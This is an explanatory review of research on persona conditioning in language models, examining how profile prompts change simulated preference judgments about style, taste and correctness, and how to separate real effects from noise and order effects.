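# Which preference judgments a persona prompt changes in a language model, and which it leaves alone

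## What is persona conditioning, and when has it changed a preference?

Persona conditioning means putting a description of a person into a language model's prompt and asking the model to answer or judge as that person would. The description, called a profile, can range from an age and a sex to a long life story. A model given a profile is called a simulated user because it stands in for a customer, a survey respondent or someone who rates a chatbot's replies.

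Developers want such stand-ins mainly because asking real people is slow and expensive. Companies train and test AI assistants on people's choices between replies, and a sample that covers many ages, countries and occupations costs even more. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) add that privacy rules make rich data about real individuals hard to collect. Businesses already use the method. In one of the twelve industry cases in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), simulated users went through the sign-up pages of a professional networking site, and their answers pointed to identity checks and document privacy as the obstacles to joining.

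A common claim is that profiles change a model's judgments of style, tone and taste but barely change judgments that the model treats as having a right answer, such as whether a solution is correct or which of two replies is more helpful. The claim is plausible and may be partly true. To test it, we have to distinguish the effect of a profile from the ordinary variation in a model's answers, and a changed answer from a more accurate one.

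### From a profile to an answer

Li and colleagues print a typical profile of a fictional person, mostly invented by a model. It describes a single 27-year-old man, born in the United States and of Chinese ancestry, who earns $185,000 as a data analyst at a marketing firm in Manhattan. He is a liberal, an atheist and a Democrat. He scores 4.2 for openness and 2.5 for neuroticism on a personality scale, plays basketball, and taps his feet when he concentrates.

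Li and colleagues sort profiles by how much of the content a model supplied. The simplest kind contains only age, sex, race and state, taken from US census data. The next kind adds facts such as income and occupation, which a model fills in from fixed categories, and a third adds political affiliation and leisure habits. In the most detailed kind, a model writes a free-form description of the whole person. As the model supplied more of the profile, the simulated results moved further from the real results of US presidential elections, and in one simulation of the 2024 race every state went Democratic.

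Other developers start from existing data. The simulation in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) samples a thousand adults from a dataset modelled on census statistics, and treats their attributes as background to daily life, with no assumption that the attributes reveal what each person likes. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026), a model writes the profiles from anonymised records of what users did. (An A/B test shows two versions of something, such as a web page, to different users to see which does better.)

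Profiles vary in wording as well as content. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers and found three common ways to introduce a person: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", or a short mock interview in which the person states her gender and ethnicity. With any of these, researchers can signal who she is by a plain description, form-like labels or a name such as Ms. Garcia. Lutz and colleagues tried all nine combinations on five models. The interview format and the names brought the simulated opinions closer to those of real survey respondents, a first hint that a model's answer depends on how the profile is phrased as well as on the person described.

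For a survey item, the prompt gives the profile, then one question and its answer options. Lutz and colleagues record the probability the model gives each option, which yields a distribution of answers for a group, and compare it with the distribution of real answers from surveys by the Pew Research Center. The distance between the two distributions is larger when more probability has to move, or has to move farther along the answer scale, to turn one into the other.

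In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave a model a person's profile, a question and two responses, and asked which response the person would prefer. The profiles described real people whose own answers the researchers had, so they could check the model's choices. Some of their data came from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on their conversations with chatbots.

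A researcher can also show a simulated user one option at a time, or ask for a rating instead of a choice. When both options appear together, models often lean towards the first, so careful researchers shuffle the order or ask once in each order.

### Five kinds of preference question

The claim about what profiles can and cannot move only makes sense once the kinds of question are apart.

- A surface preference concerns how a reply is written: its style, tone, length or format. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, have a model choose between two captions for the same photograph, once as a picture-book editor who wants a short sentence that a six-year-old can read, and once as a magazine editor who wants vivid and varied prose.
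- A taste is a liking for one thing over another where nobody is mistaken. Li and colleagues asked simulated Americans whether they would rather watch *La La Land* or *Transformers*.
- A correctness judgment has an answer that does not depend on who is asking. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models mark answers as right or wrong while the prompt casts them as, for instance, a strict or a lenient grader.
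- A judgment of overall helpfulness asks which of two assistant replies is better, all things considered. The PRISM choices in Dong and colleagues' test are of this kind.
- A contested value question is one on which informed people disagree because their values differ. Pew's surveys contain many, on subjects such as race and gender.

Correctness is the clearest case of a single-answer question, one that the model treats as having one correct or sensible answer. Helpfulness is harder to classify, because a model may treat it as a matter of fact even though two users with different needs may have good reason to choose differently. Other boundaries are also unclear. For example, one of the story judges that Shen and colleagues built favours stories in which wrongdoers make amends over equally well-written stories of punishment, a taste in fiction that includes a moral view.

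Profiles of all five kinds also differ in whether they state the preference outright or leave the model to infer it. Dong and colleagues draw this distinction when discussing a set of Reddit posts on which GPT-4 picked the right response 94.6% of the time. If a profile mentions a love of the outdoors and one of the two responses praises hiking, the model only has to match the words, and they compare the task to following an instruction. By contrast, knowing that someone is a doctor helps little in guessing what she likes to drink. A large effect from a profile that states the preference is therefore weak evidence that a few demographic facts would have the same effect.

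### Shift and fidelity

Shift is how far a profile moves the model from its default judgment, the answer it gives with no profile in the prompt. Fidelity is how closely the new answer matches the real person's or group's answer. A profile can produce a large shift with low fidelity.

Suppose a researcher has 200 either-or questions and knows which option a retired nurse chose on each. With no profile, the model picks the nurse's option on 130, or 65%. The researcher adds the nurse's profile, asks again, and 20 answers change. The flip rate is the share of either-or choices that change when a profile is added or replaces another, so here it is 10%.

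Some of those 20 answers would have changed anyway. When the researcher reruns the original prompt, 8 answers change, a flip rate of 4%. When the researcher adds an irrelevant profile instead, 14 change, or 7%. Flip rates from a rerun, a rewording or an irrelevant profile make up the noise floor. The irrelevant profile is the fairer comparison because it also lengthens the prompt and describes somebody. Compared with it, the content of the nurse's profile accounts for about 6 changes in 200. That gap is roughly one standard error at this sample size, so it could easily be due to chance.

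Comparing the model's answers with the nurse's own choices shows whether the changes helped. Each question has two options, so every change either gains or loses a match with her choice. Of the 20 changes, 9 gain a match and 11 lose one, so the model now matches her on 128 questions instead of 130, and its accuracy falls from 65% to 64%. Someone who looked only at the flip rate would correctly report that the model had responded to the profile, but might wrongly conclude that it had learned something about the nurse.

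A low flip rate can also be mistaken for a failure of persona conditioning. If the nurse holds the most common opinion on nearly everything, the model's default answers already match hers, and a faithful profile should change almost nothing. On questions with a correct answer, a low flip rate is usually desirable, since a sum has the same answer for a nurse and a banker. *Principled Personas* (2025) therefore treats fidelity to relevant attributes and robustness to irrelevant ones as separate requirements and measures each one.

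Real data can also separate a model's response to a persona from its accuracy. In Dong and colleagues' main test, GPT-4 matched the real person's choice on 72.8% of the PRISM pairs, where guessing would give 50%. To see how much of that accuracy came from the profile, we can compare it with their rerun, which cut the profile down to its least important feature. Summing their tallies, GPT-4 was right on 720 of 991 PRISM choices with the full profile and 723 of 995 with the stripped one, or 72.7% both times. Nearly all of its accuracy on PRISM was therefore available without knowing much about the person. The full profile did help on Pew survey questions, where GPT-4 scored 63.4% with it and 58.8% with the stripped one.

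Fidelity to a group is a looser standard than fidelity to individuals. If 60 of 100 real people say yes and 60 of their 100 simulated counterparts say yes, the simulation matches the group perfectly, even if many of the simulated yeses come from counterparts of people who said no.

### Agreement, and how much of it to expect

Raw agreement flatters. Two judges who each choose the first option nine times in ten will agree on 82% of questions without ever reading them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce given how often each judge picks each option, and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

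κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If two judges agree on 76% of items and would agree on 51% by chance, kappa is (0.76 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.51, so their agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect.

People do not always repeat their own earlier judgments, so perfect agreement is rarely the right target for a simulator. Researchers instead use the rate at which people do repeat them, called the self-consistency ceiling, as the upper limit. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person had scored the identical reply to the identical prompt 15 to 90 points apart. It searched only for gaps of at least 15 points, so the 44 cases show that such gaps occur but not how often. *PRISM-X* (2026) asked 530 PRISM participants whether their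 earlier statement of preferences still held.

A simulator can score above the ceiling set by a person's agreement with herself. If someone choosing between two options gives her usual answer nine times in ten, two of her sittings will agree 82% of the time, but a simulator that always gives her usual answer will match her 90% of the time. Still, a score of 70% is much better against a ceiling of 80% than against one of 100%.

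The profile also limits accuracy. Dong and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess from the same profiles how people had answered 300 survey items. The majority answer of three workers was correct 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. When humans with the same information do about as well as the model, its errors probably come from what the profile leaves out.

### How large the noise can be

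Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured rerun noise without personas. He asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the better of two replies on 29 tasks, fifty times per task, with the order of the replies shuffled. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for their task. Yagubyan calls this the flip rate, but the flip rate in the nurse example compares one run with another. If 14% of the verdicts on a task go against the majority, two single runs will disagree about 24% of the time, since either run may give the minority verdict.

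The instability varied widely across tasks. The median task had only 4% to 6% dissenting verdicts, but more than a quarter of the tasks had over 20%. The two models agreed on 76% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.51. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases he tested. The study is small and its models are now old. It is also a stress test, because he deliberately chose pairs of good replies that differed in manner.

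Studies of surface preference naturally use pairs of good replies that differ in tone. Verdicts on these pairs will be unstable with or without a profile, while verdicts on a right answer paired with a plainly wrong one will be stable. If profiles flip 15% of style choices and 3% of correctness choices, part of the difference may be noise that exists without a profile, so each kind of question needs its own noise floor.

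Some studies do find changes larger than the baseline variation. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) measured how much the brands that chatbots recommended overlapped from one run to the next, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means no brand in common. Reruns of the same prompt overlapped by 0.50 to 0.61, while runs under different personas overlapped by only 0.22 to 0.35. For surface preferences, *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) used neutral paraphrases of each prompt as a control. The paraphrases largely preserved the original preferences between models, while personalised rewrites often changed them. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) used a stricter control, adding irrelevant "placebo" details about the person, and these details changed models' annotations substantially.

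### Three checks on one set of simulated judges

*The Missing Coefficients*, from September 2026, shows how much the choice of noise check matters. Shen and colleagues wanted to personalise a model using only a user's choices between pairs of outputs. They trained small specialist versions of a model, each good at one thing, inferred from the choices how much weight a user puts on each quality, and blended the specialists in those proportions. Most of the users were simulated. For radiology, a language model played a role, read two summaries of the same findings and picked one. The roles included a ward clinician and an emergency clinician, whose profiles state the preference outright. For the ward clinician, "missing information is worse than extra length", and the emergency clinician is told to take the shorter summary whenever both give the urgent conclusion.

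The model judged each pair in both orders, and Shen and colleagues counted a verdict only if it was the same both times. On radiology summaries, the personalised blend beat an equal-parts blend in 88.4% of the decided comparisons, but 34.9% of all verdicts changed with the order. If ties and those inconsistent verdicts each count as half a win, the personalised blend's win rate falls to 74.0%.

Repeating the judgments gave the most reassuring result. Shen and colleagues reran the same 451 summary pairs about thirteen hours later, and also repeated 200 caption pairs for each persona. Kappa between the runs was 0.90 to 0.97 for summaries and 0.92 to 0.99 for captions. Where both runs produced a decided verdict, they agreed at least 99.6% of the time. However, the judge ran at temperature zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from a model's output, so high repeatability is close to a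 minimum requirement. Yagubyan's main experiment used the default temperature of 1.

Replacing the original judge with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, a model from another company, mostly preserved the direction of the results but sometimes changed their size a lot. Against the equal-parts blend, the personalised summaries won 90.4% of decided comparisons under the original judge and 92.8% under gpt-5-mini. Against a rival method that trains a separate model for each persona, their win rate rose from 55.4%, which is nearly even, to 83.3%.

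Rewording the profiles changed the results most. Shen and colleagues had six pairs of personas in which each persona's judge preferred the model fitted to its own choices over the model fitted to the other's. When they paraphrased the judges' descriptions and kept everything else fixed, five of these six reversals held. The exception was the ward clinician against the emergency clinician. Rewording the ward clinician's description raised order-inconsistent judgments from 49.4% to 73.4%. That left 119 decided comparisons out of 451, and the model built for the ward clinician won only 34.5% of them. This judge could repeat its judgments almost perfectly, but it lost the preference when the same person was described in other words. The rewording test is therefore the relevant one for a claim about ward clinicians, rather than about one description of them.

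All of these checks measure reliability. The human evidence comes from one of the paper's own authors, who judged captions as the picture-book editor and as the magazine editor, following the same written instructions as the persona-prompted model. This person preferred the picture-book model by 89 wins to 5 in one role and the magazine model by 93 to 3 in the other. Whether real ward clinicians would choose as the simulated one did is a question of fidelity, and Shen and colleagues say they have not tested their results on a broader population of human users.

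## Do personas change preferences about style, tone, length and format?

Personas do change these preferences, and they change them a lot when the profile describes the kind of writing the person likes. In the clearest experiment, judges with two different profiles compared the same pairs of answers and disagreed about at least 88% of them. When the model has to infer the person's taste in writing from the profile, the effect is smaller and noise becomes a plausible explanation for it. Few real readers have taken part in this work, so we know much more about whether personas change a model's preferences than about whether the changed preferences match those of real people.

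### The same answers under four profiles

Many people choose a chatbot by "vibe-testing" it, trying it on a few of their own tasks and going by how the answers feel. *From Feelings to Metrics* (April 2026) turns this habit into a procedure. It begins with a survey of 51 mostly technical volunteers, of whom 82% had vibe-tested a model and 86% had used one that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When judging an answer, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well it fitted into their work.

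The researchers then wrote four profiles of people who want help with Python. The Beginner is an undergraduate on a statistics course who needs code that is "very clear and well-explained". The Intermediate learner cares most about getting a correct solution and appreciates clarifications. The AI Researcher needs efficient code that is easy to modify and trace, and the Advanced developer wants efficient solutions with minimal guidance and concise outputs. Each profile also includes weights from 1 to 5 for seven qualities of an answer, including clarity, tone and cognitive load (how taxing the answer is to read).

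The tasks were short programming problems with automatic tests. Two models solved each problem, and up to three judge models compared the solutions on behalf of one of the four people, judging one quality at a time and seeing the solutions in both orders. If only one solution passed the tests, it won. Otherwise, the winner was chosen by weighting the judgments on each quality.

Take GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model. On the problems as originally worded, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons under the Beginner profile and 91% under the Advanced profile. The researchers generated one answer per prompt, so the judges saw the same pairs of answers both times, and at least 88% of the verdicts must have changed with the profile. A neutral rewording of the problems moved the two win rates by only 3 and 2 points. (A steady win rate can hide verdicts that flip in both directions, so this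 is a rougher noise check than a flip rate.)

Almost all of these verdicts concerned presentation, because the two models rarely differed in correctness. When the researchers counted a tie wherever both solutions passed the tests, 94% of the comparisons on the original problems became ties. This explains why GPT-5.1 won only 1% of the time under the Intermediate learner profile, even though that profile puts correctness first.

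GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote at length, like a tutor. On the original problems, the judges often preferred GPT-OSS-20B for clarity and tone and GPT-5.1 for cognitive load. The weights in the profiles hardly mattered. With all seven qualities weighted equally, GPT-5.1 still won 4% of comparisons for the Beginner and 91% for the Advanced developer. The profiles seem instead to have changed which answer the judges considered clearer or better suited to the person described.

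This design gave every judge a profile, so the results measure how verdicts differ between profiles, not how far a profile shifts them from the default. Either the Beginner or the Advanced verdicts could be close to what the judges would have chosen without one.

### Rewriting the question as well as the judge

The researchers gave the judge a profile and also had a model rewrite each problem as that person might have asked it. The study's main claim concerns these rewrites. One problem asks for a function that checks whether two numbers differ at exactly one bit position. In the Beginner's version, a student taking introductory statistics asks for the same function with a short explanation before every block of code, only basic Python, and a few small experiments to try afterwards. The Advanced developer's version asks for the final code and a very brief note on the idea and its complexity,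 "with no extra commentary".

The table shows how GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B in *From Feelings to Metrics* changed with the wording. Each column gives the results for one profile given to the judge.

| Wording of the problem | Beginner | Intermediate | AI Researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| One to three words added | 16% | not tested | not tested | 84% |
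| Full rewrite for the persona | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |

Within a column, the judge's profile stays the same and only the problem's wording changes. For the Beginner, the full rewrite raised GPT-5.1's win rate by 74 points, from a large loss to a clear win, so the reversal came from the rewritten prompts. For the Advanced developer, the rewrite lowered the win rate by 33 points but didn't change the winner.

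In the top row, where the wording is constant and only the judge's profile changes, the gap between Beginner and Advanced is 88 points. The profile alone therefore produced the largest difference in the table, although the paper's headline is about the combination of profile and wording. After the full rewrite, the gap is only 19 points and in the opposite direction, so the two effects don't simply add. The bottom-row gap can't be separated into profile and wording effects, because no Advanced judge read the answers to the Beginner's questions.

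The Beginner's reversal probably involved no change of taste. GPT-5.1 is brief by default but can write like a tutor on request. If the simulated Beginner liked tutor-like answers throughout, the rewrite only changed which model supplied them. A finding that personalisation changes the preferred model therefore doesn't show that preferences changed, because a fixed preference and two models that can adapt their style would give the same result.

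Prompt length alone does not explain the effect. The third row comes from tiny edits, such as asking for "a simple function" or "an efficient function". The edited prompts were mostly shorter than the neutral paraphrases, but both win rates still moved slightly in the same direction as with the full rewrites. The full rewrites also add context, constraints and a requested style, and the study does not separate their effects.

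Results differed for other pairs of models. The Beginner preferred GPT-5.1 to the older GPT-4o 9% of the time on the original problems and 94% of the time after rewriting. Gemini-3-Pro and the small Gemma-3-4B were about level on the original problems for every profile except the Advanced developer. After rewriting, the other three profiles preferred Gemini at least 90% of the time. For two sizes of Qwen3, the Beginner's result was 54% both before and after rewriting. Two models from one family may write too similarly for a profile to choose between them, so a small persona effect can reflect the options being compared as much as the judge.

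### How far people agreed with the judges

The judge models agreed with one another on 78% of verdicts on average (kappa 0.39). As a human baseline, six graduate students each spent about an hour on 12 comparisons, choosing the answer that would better serve either the Beginner or the Advanced developer.

On the original problems, the students agreed with the models on 89.5% of overall verdicts (kappa 0.78), close to the 94.4% at which they agreed with each other. They agreed with the models less about the reasons. Agreement was 88% on tone, but 57% on clarity and 55% on cognitive load, partly because people and models differed over when to call a tie. On the rewritten problems, the students agreed with the models 50% of the time and with each other only 40% of the time, with kappas slightly below zero. Only 8 of the 32 distinct comparisons used rewritten problems, and the students reported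 skimming the longer answers. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

The human check therefore supports the large effect of the judge's profile but does not confirm the reversals from rewriting. Even that support is limited, because the researchers had removed comparisons on which the judge models disagreed too much, which makes agreement with people easier to reach. The students were also imagining a beginner, so their answers confirm that other people interpret the profile as the models do, but not that real beginners prefer the tutor's answers. A handful of real beginners would be more informative on that question than many graduate students.

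### One verdict, four explanations

Explanations of fact-checks allow a cleaner test, because the verdict can stay fixed while its presentation varies. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model write four explanations of the same verdict for each claim. One gave the verdict first with the shortest sufficient support, one went through the evidence source by source, one spelled out the reasoning, and one used everyday language. A second model checked that all four were faithful to the evidence and differed in style. The content was not perfectly constant, since each style could draw on different evidence.

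A simulated reader, run on the open model Qwen3.8-27B, then chose the explanation it preferred. The reader's profile listed age, gender, education, news habits and topics of interest, along with ratings of low, moderate or high for deliberate analysis, reliance on intuition, and willingness to consider opposing evidence. The profile did not mention a preferred kind of writing, and the prompt included an instruction not to invent one.

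In a trial with 30 claims and three readers per claim, the model chose an explanation four times for each reader, with the explanations in a different order each time. Wen and colleagues kept a choice only if it won in at least three of the four orders, which 76.7% did. Among the kept choices, the model chose different explanations for two readers of the same claim 46.4% of the time.

Rechecking the choices in a further order, to estimate the noise, changed 29% of them for the same reader. The true noise rate is probably lower, because the recheck compares a single, erratic reading with a choice that had already survived several. So the profiles very likely had some effect. But the trial has only 90 reader-claim pairs, and the gap between 46% and 29% is about two standard errors, treating the pairs as independent.

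When the model read each set of explanations only once, different personas disagreed 34.4% of the time, while the same persona changed its choice 41.1% of the time when the explanations were reordered. Order therefore mattered more than persona. A study that asks each persona once, in shuffled order, could easily report this order effect as a difference between people.

Wen and colleagues also ran a larger test, which gives stronger evidence. They trained a small model on the simulated choices to rewrite an explanation for a given profile. For 271 new claims with ten readers each, they compared the version written for each reader with one written for another, randomly chosen reader of the same claim. The same model wrote both versions, so a difference in general writing skill could not explain the result. Qwen3.8-27B, playing the intended reader, preferred that reader's version in both orders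 55.9% of the time and the other version in both orders 13.4% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, its choice changed with the order.

GPT-5.6-Luna, which had not supplied the training preferences, showed a smaller margin of 40.8% against 21.4%. When the rival version came from the least similar of the other nine readers, the margins widened to 70.4% against 9.5% for Qwen and 52.7% against 17.4% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Order effects alone would not widen the margin as the readers become less alike.

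The published examples suggest that much of the adaptation is in length and detail. On the claim that plants can absorb all the carbon dioxide people emit, two simulated readers with high deliberation scores got two paragraphs each, including a note on what the evidence did not establish. A simulated reader with low deliberation and high intuition got two short sentences. This is a reasonable guess about who likes long explanations, but it came from the model that played the readers, and no human readers took part. Wen and colleagues name large-scale human data as the next step.

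### Writing for a person and choosing as that person

These experiments combine three tasks that are easy to confuse. In the rewritten programming problems, a model wrote as a beginner would. The competing assistants wrote for a beginner. Only the third task, choosing between two answers as a beginner would, concerns preference. A student who types hurried questions in lower case may still want answers in full sentences, so a convincing imitation of her messages is poor evidence about what she likes to read.

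Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, tested choosing and writing separately. They took existing data in which people had picked one of two replies, and asked models to describe a person who would prefer the chosen reply, then a person who would prefer the rejected one. Developers normally just treat the chosen reply as better. The study used 300 pairs from each of four datasets, leaving out unsafe replies and, for one dataset taken from Reddit, replies with few upvotes.

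GPT-4o then received one description and both replies, and was asked which reply that person would prefer. When Llama-3.1-405B, the largest Llama model, wrote the descriptions, GPT-4o picked the intended reply 91% of the time. If that figure averages over both descriptions of each pair, then for at least 82% of the pairs GPT-4o must have changed its choice when the description changed. A 9% error rate over two judgments per pair can affect at most 18% of the pairs.

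In one of the question-answering datasets, the descriptions mostly came down to length. For chosen replies, the most distinctive words included "meticulous" and "diverse", and for rejected ones "to-the-point" and "concise". Three doctoral students rated 80 descriptions and found those for rejected replies about as plausible as the others, though likely to fit somewhat fewer people. Someone who prefers the short reply is thus an ordinary reader whose taste lost the vote. (A general liking for long replies, among people as well as models, complicates judgments of overall helpfulness.)

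Writing for the described person was harder. A Llama model trained in the usual way on chosen and rejected replies, then given a persona in its prompt, adapted partly to common needs and rarely to uncommon ones. In one example, it advised a sober user to hire a bartender. Balepur and colleagues then trained the same small model with the inferred descriptions attached. They used a score that combines fit to the person with quality, where 0 means no better than ordinary training and 100 means winning every decided comparison. The average gain was 23.7 with descriptions inferred from rejected replies and 13.4 with descriptions inferred from chosen replies.

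The judge behind those scores was weak, agreeing with two of the authors on fit to the person only 62% of the time. The human test was small, but it is the only one in this section whose raters were the people described. Eight students wrote 144 personas in total and rated the replies to their own personas. They found the persona-trained model clearly more personal and no worse at answering on prompts from one dataset, but the improvement was minor on prompts from the other. They were rating how well a model wrote for them, however, so the result does not show that a simulated judge would have made the same choices.

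### Is a stated preference just an order?

The large numbers above could all have arisen without any model simulating a person. Every description in Balepur and colleagues' data has the form "The user is [attribute] and prefers [explanation of preference]". The judge can match the stated preference and ignore the attribute, as in the Reddit test that Dong and colleagues compared to following an instruction. Balepur and colleagues write that "personas are instructions" to explain why a model without persona training might still follow one.

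*Personalized Soups* (Jang et al., 2023), a precursor of this practice, trained separate models for separate preferences and then merged them. The preferences came in opposing pairs, such as concise versus informative replies, or replies a schoolchild could follow versus replies only a doctoral student in the field could. Each "user" was defined only by these preferences, so a language model choosing between replies on the user's behalf was following an instruction about style. This was a sensible way to test whether merged models can satisfy several demands at once, but it gives no reason to think that a model knows what any particular person likes.

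The vibe-testing profiles are more detailed, but their sentences about style seem to cause much of their effect. Besides the four invented people, the researchers built a profile from the videos of *Fireship*, a YouTube channel on programming. It describes an expert who also likes simple, tutorial-style explanations because the audience needs them. On the original problems, GPT-5.1 won 28% of comparisons under this profile and 91% under the invented Advanced developer. Both profiles describe experts, and the obvious difference is the kind of explanation each is said to prefer. The test used only 25 problems, but a difference of 63 percentage points is hard to attribute to the small sample alone.

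Wen and colleagues' readers are the best answer to the objection, since their profiles contain no style request and their choices still differed by more than the order of the options would explain. The answer is only partial, because a trait like "a higher preference for deliberate analysis in everyday decisions" strongly suggests that the reader likes detailed explanations. A profile with only age, sex and occupation would be a harder test, and the effect would probably be even smaller.

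The objection matters most when the simulated user is supposed to supply information that the developer lacks. A company that wants to know how long a reply retired nurses like to read will learn nothing from a profile of a retired nurse who likes short replies, because the answer was written into it. The objection matters less when someone tells an assistant that she wants short answers. The developer then needs the assistant to obey her, and a judge that checks for short answers is useful.

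A model that follows a person's stated preferences can still mispredict her choices, even when she stated those preferences herself. Wen and colleagues build their method on comparisons because psychological research suggests that people struggle to describe their preferences but can more easily choose between concrete alternatives. Balepur and colleagues leave open whether users can describe their needs accurately. A developer who says he wants concise answers may still pick the longer one when it explains the bug he is trying to fix. A judge that always followed his stated preference would choose the shorter answer, so following the profile more strictly would make it wrong about him more often.

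## Do personas change tastes and everyday choices?

Personas change tastes and everyday choices most reliably when the profile states the taste. In the largest test, the best models acted on a stated trait more than 80% of the time, even though it was one detail among hundreds. When the profile only implies a taste, models readily infer one, but there is little evidence that real people who fit the profile share it. When nothing in the profile is relevant to the choice, adding more detail often makes little difference.

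One profile can state some preferences, imply others, and give no information about the rest. Suppose it describes a 52-year-old vegan who runs a hair salon. The word "vegan" tells the model what she won't eat, and her job suggests that she would like an online shop to sell shampoo in bulk. Nothing in the profile indicates which of two banking app layouts she would prefer. A model playing her will answer all three questions equally fluently, so the answers alone don't show which of them are based on the profile.

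### A vegan orders dinner

The largest test is *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits. Huang, Wang and colleagues build each task in three steps.

First, they pick a trait, such as a vegan diet, and a contrasting value that would lead to the opposite choice. They then draw a fictional person with that trait from a corpus of a million profiles and put the whole profile, which includes hundreds of other attributes, in the model's prompt.

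Second, they write an everyday errand on which the vegan and her opposite would choose differently. The errand never names the trait or mentions a test. (In their worked example, they say the word "vegan" appears in no prompt, but they seem to mean no task prompt, since the profile has to contain the trait.) The model is therefore given the fact that the person is vegan, but has to infer that this matters when she orders dinner.

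Third, they write a check on what the model did. About four fifths of the checks are simple rules applied to things like a ticked option or the contents of a shopping basket. The rest cover conversations, which a language model judges.

Many of the errands come in more than one setting, with the same profile each time. The vegan's dinner comes in all four:

- In the survey, the model answers three questions, each offering two plant-based dishes and two with meat, such as chickpea curry and beef lasagne. It passes only if all three answers are plant-based, which a random guesser would manage 12.5% of the time.
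- In the chat, the model plays the vegan asking an AI assistant for dinner ideas. The assistant keeps tempting her with animal products ("just one salmon night?"), and the model passes only if it refuses every time.
- On the web, the model orders from a mock restaurant site, and everything in the submitted order has to be plant-based.
- In the desktop app, it places a similar order in a food-delivery program, which it operates by looking at the screen and clicking.

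Huang and colleagues tested 20 models. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra 82.1%. The weakest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, passed 50.5%.

Some failures weren't due to a lack of ability. In one task, the model chose apps for a new device on behalf of someone sceptical of social media. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 used the interface without trouble but installed photo-sharing and public-feed apps. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model with a lower overall score, chose an encrypted notes app and a weather app that asked for few permissions. The stronger models may have defaulted to what people usually put on a new phone, but the paper doesn't establish why they failed.

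### Tastes under pressure

Pass rates vary a lot by kind of trait and by setting. The table gives the median pass rate across models for seven of the sixteen categories that Huang and colleagues report.

| Kind of trait | Survey | Chat | Web | Desktop app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 81.2% | 49.3% | 68.1% | 73.0% |
| Media | 85.1% | 49.0% | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Sport | 66.7% | 34.4% | 52.9% | 48.4% |
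| Health habits | 100% | 71.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Values (what motivates the person) | 86.2% | 87.8% | 86.2% | 73.5% |
| Attitude to risk | 75.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 82.4% |
| Worldview | 82.4% | 59.3% | 83.7% | 73.4% |

Scores for food, media and sport fall by more than 30 points between survey and chat. Scores for values and attitudes to risk don't fall at all, and those for health habits fall from a higher starting point. Huang and colleagues conclude that models are easily talked out of everyday preferences when someone suggests an alternative. If this is right, tastes may be easy to set with a profile but also easy to undo in conversation.

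However, the columns contain different tasks, so the fall may partly reflect harder tasks in the chat column. To control for this, Huang and colleagues compared six OpenAI models on 140 single-trait scenarios that existed in all four settings. GPT-6 Astra passed 85.0% in the survey and 85.7% in the chat, so it no longer did worse in chat. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much weaker model, still dropped by 15.7 points. The matched scenarios cover all kinds of trait, and Huang and colleagues don't break them down by domain, so we can't tell how much of the fall in food or sport would remain in the same comparison. The large falls in the table probably overstate the effect of conversation on the strongest models' tastes.

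Astra's averages matched between survey and chat, but its outcome differed on 27 of the 140 scenarios (19%), 13 in one direction and 14 in the other. Part of that is ordinary noise. When Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna three times on the same tasks, pairs of runs disagreed on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on the model and setting, and chat was the least repeatable. Astra's 19% is within that range.

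The median model passed 72.7% of the sport tasks that tested a single trait and 44.4% of those that tested several. The drop may just be arithmetic, although it looks like models have trouble combining tastes. If a model passes each check 72.7% of the time and the checks are independent, it will pass two together 53% of the time and three together 38% of the time. Huang and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and say that only matched versions of the same scenario would show whether combining traits adds difficulty.

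The finding that health habits are steady also rests on very few tasks, since the chat figure of 71.4% appears to be five out of seven. The benchmark's best-known example, the vegan diet, is a health habit and so belongs to one of its easiest categories.

A diet may hold better than a taste in sport because veganism is a rule that one salmon dinner breaks, whereas a football fan can watch tennis for an evening and still be a football fan. The chat tasks reward models for resisting the other speaker's suggestions, but real people with ordinary likes often accept them, so some of the failures on food, media and sport could be lifelike. We would need to know how often real football fans give way before deciding whether 34.4% is too low.

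### What a pass does not establish

Huang and colleagues say their benchmark tests whether a model acts consistently with its profile, not whether it predicts what people do. They argue that consistency is a prerequisite for prediction, which seems right for a trait like veganism. But a pass rate of 84.7% doesn't show how accurately the model predicts people's choices, because the people in the profiles are invented and there are no real choices to compare with the model's.

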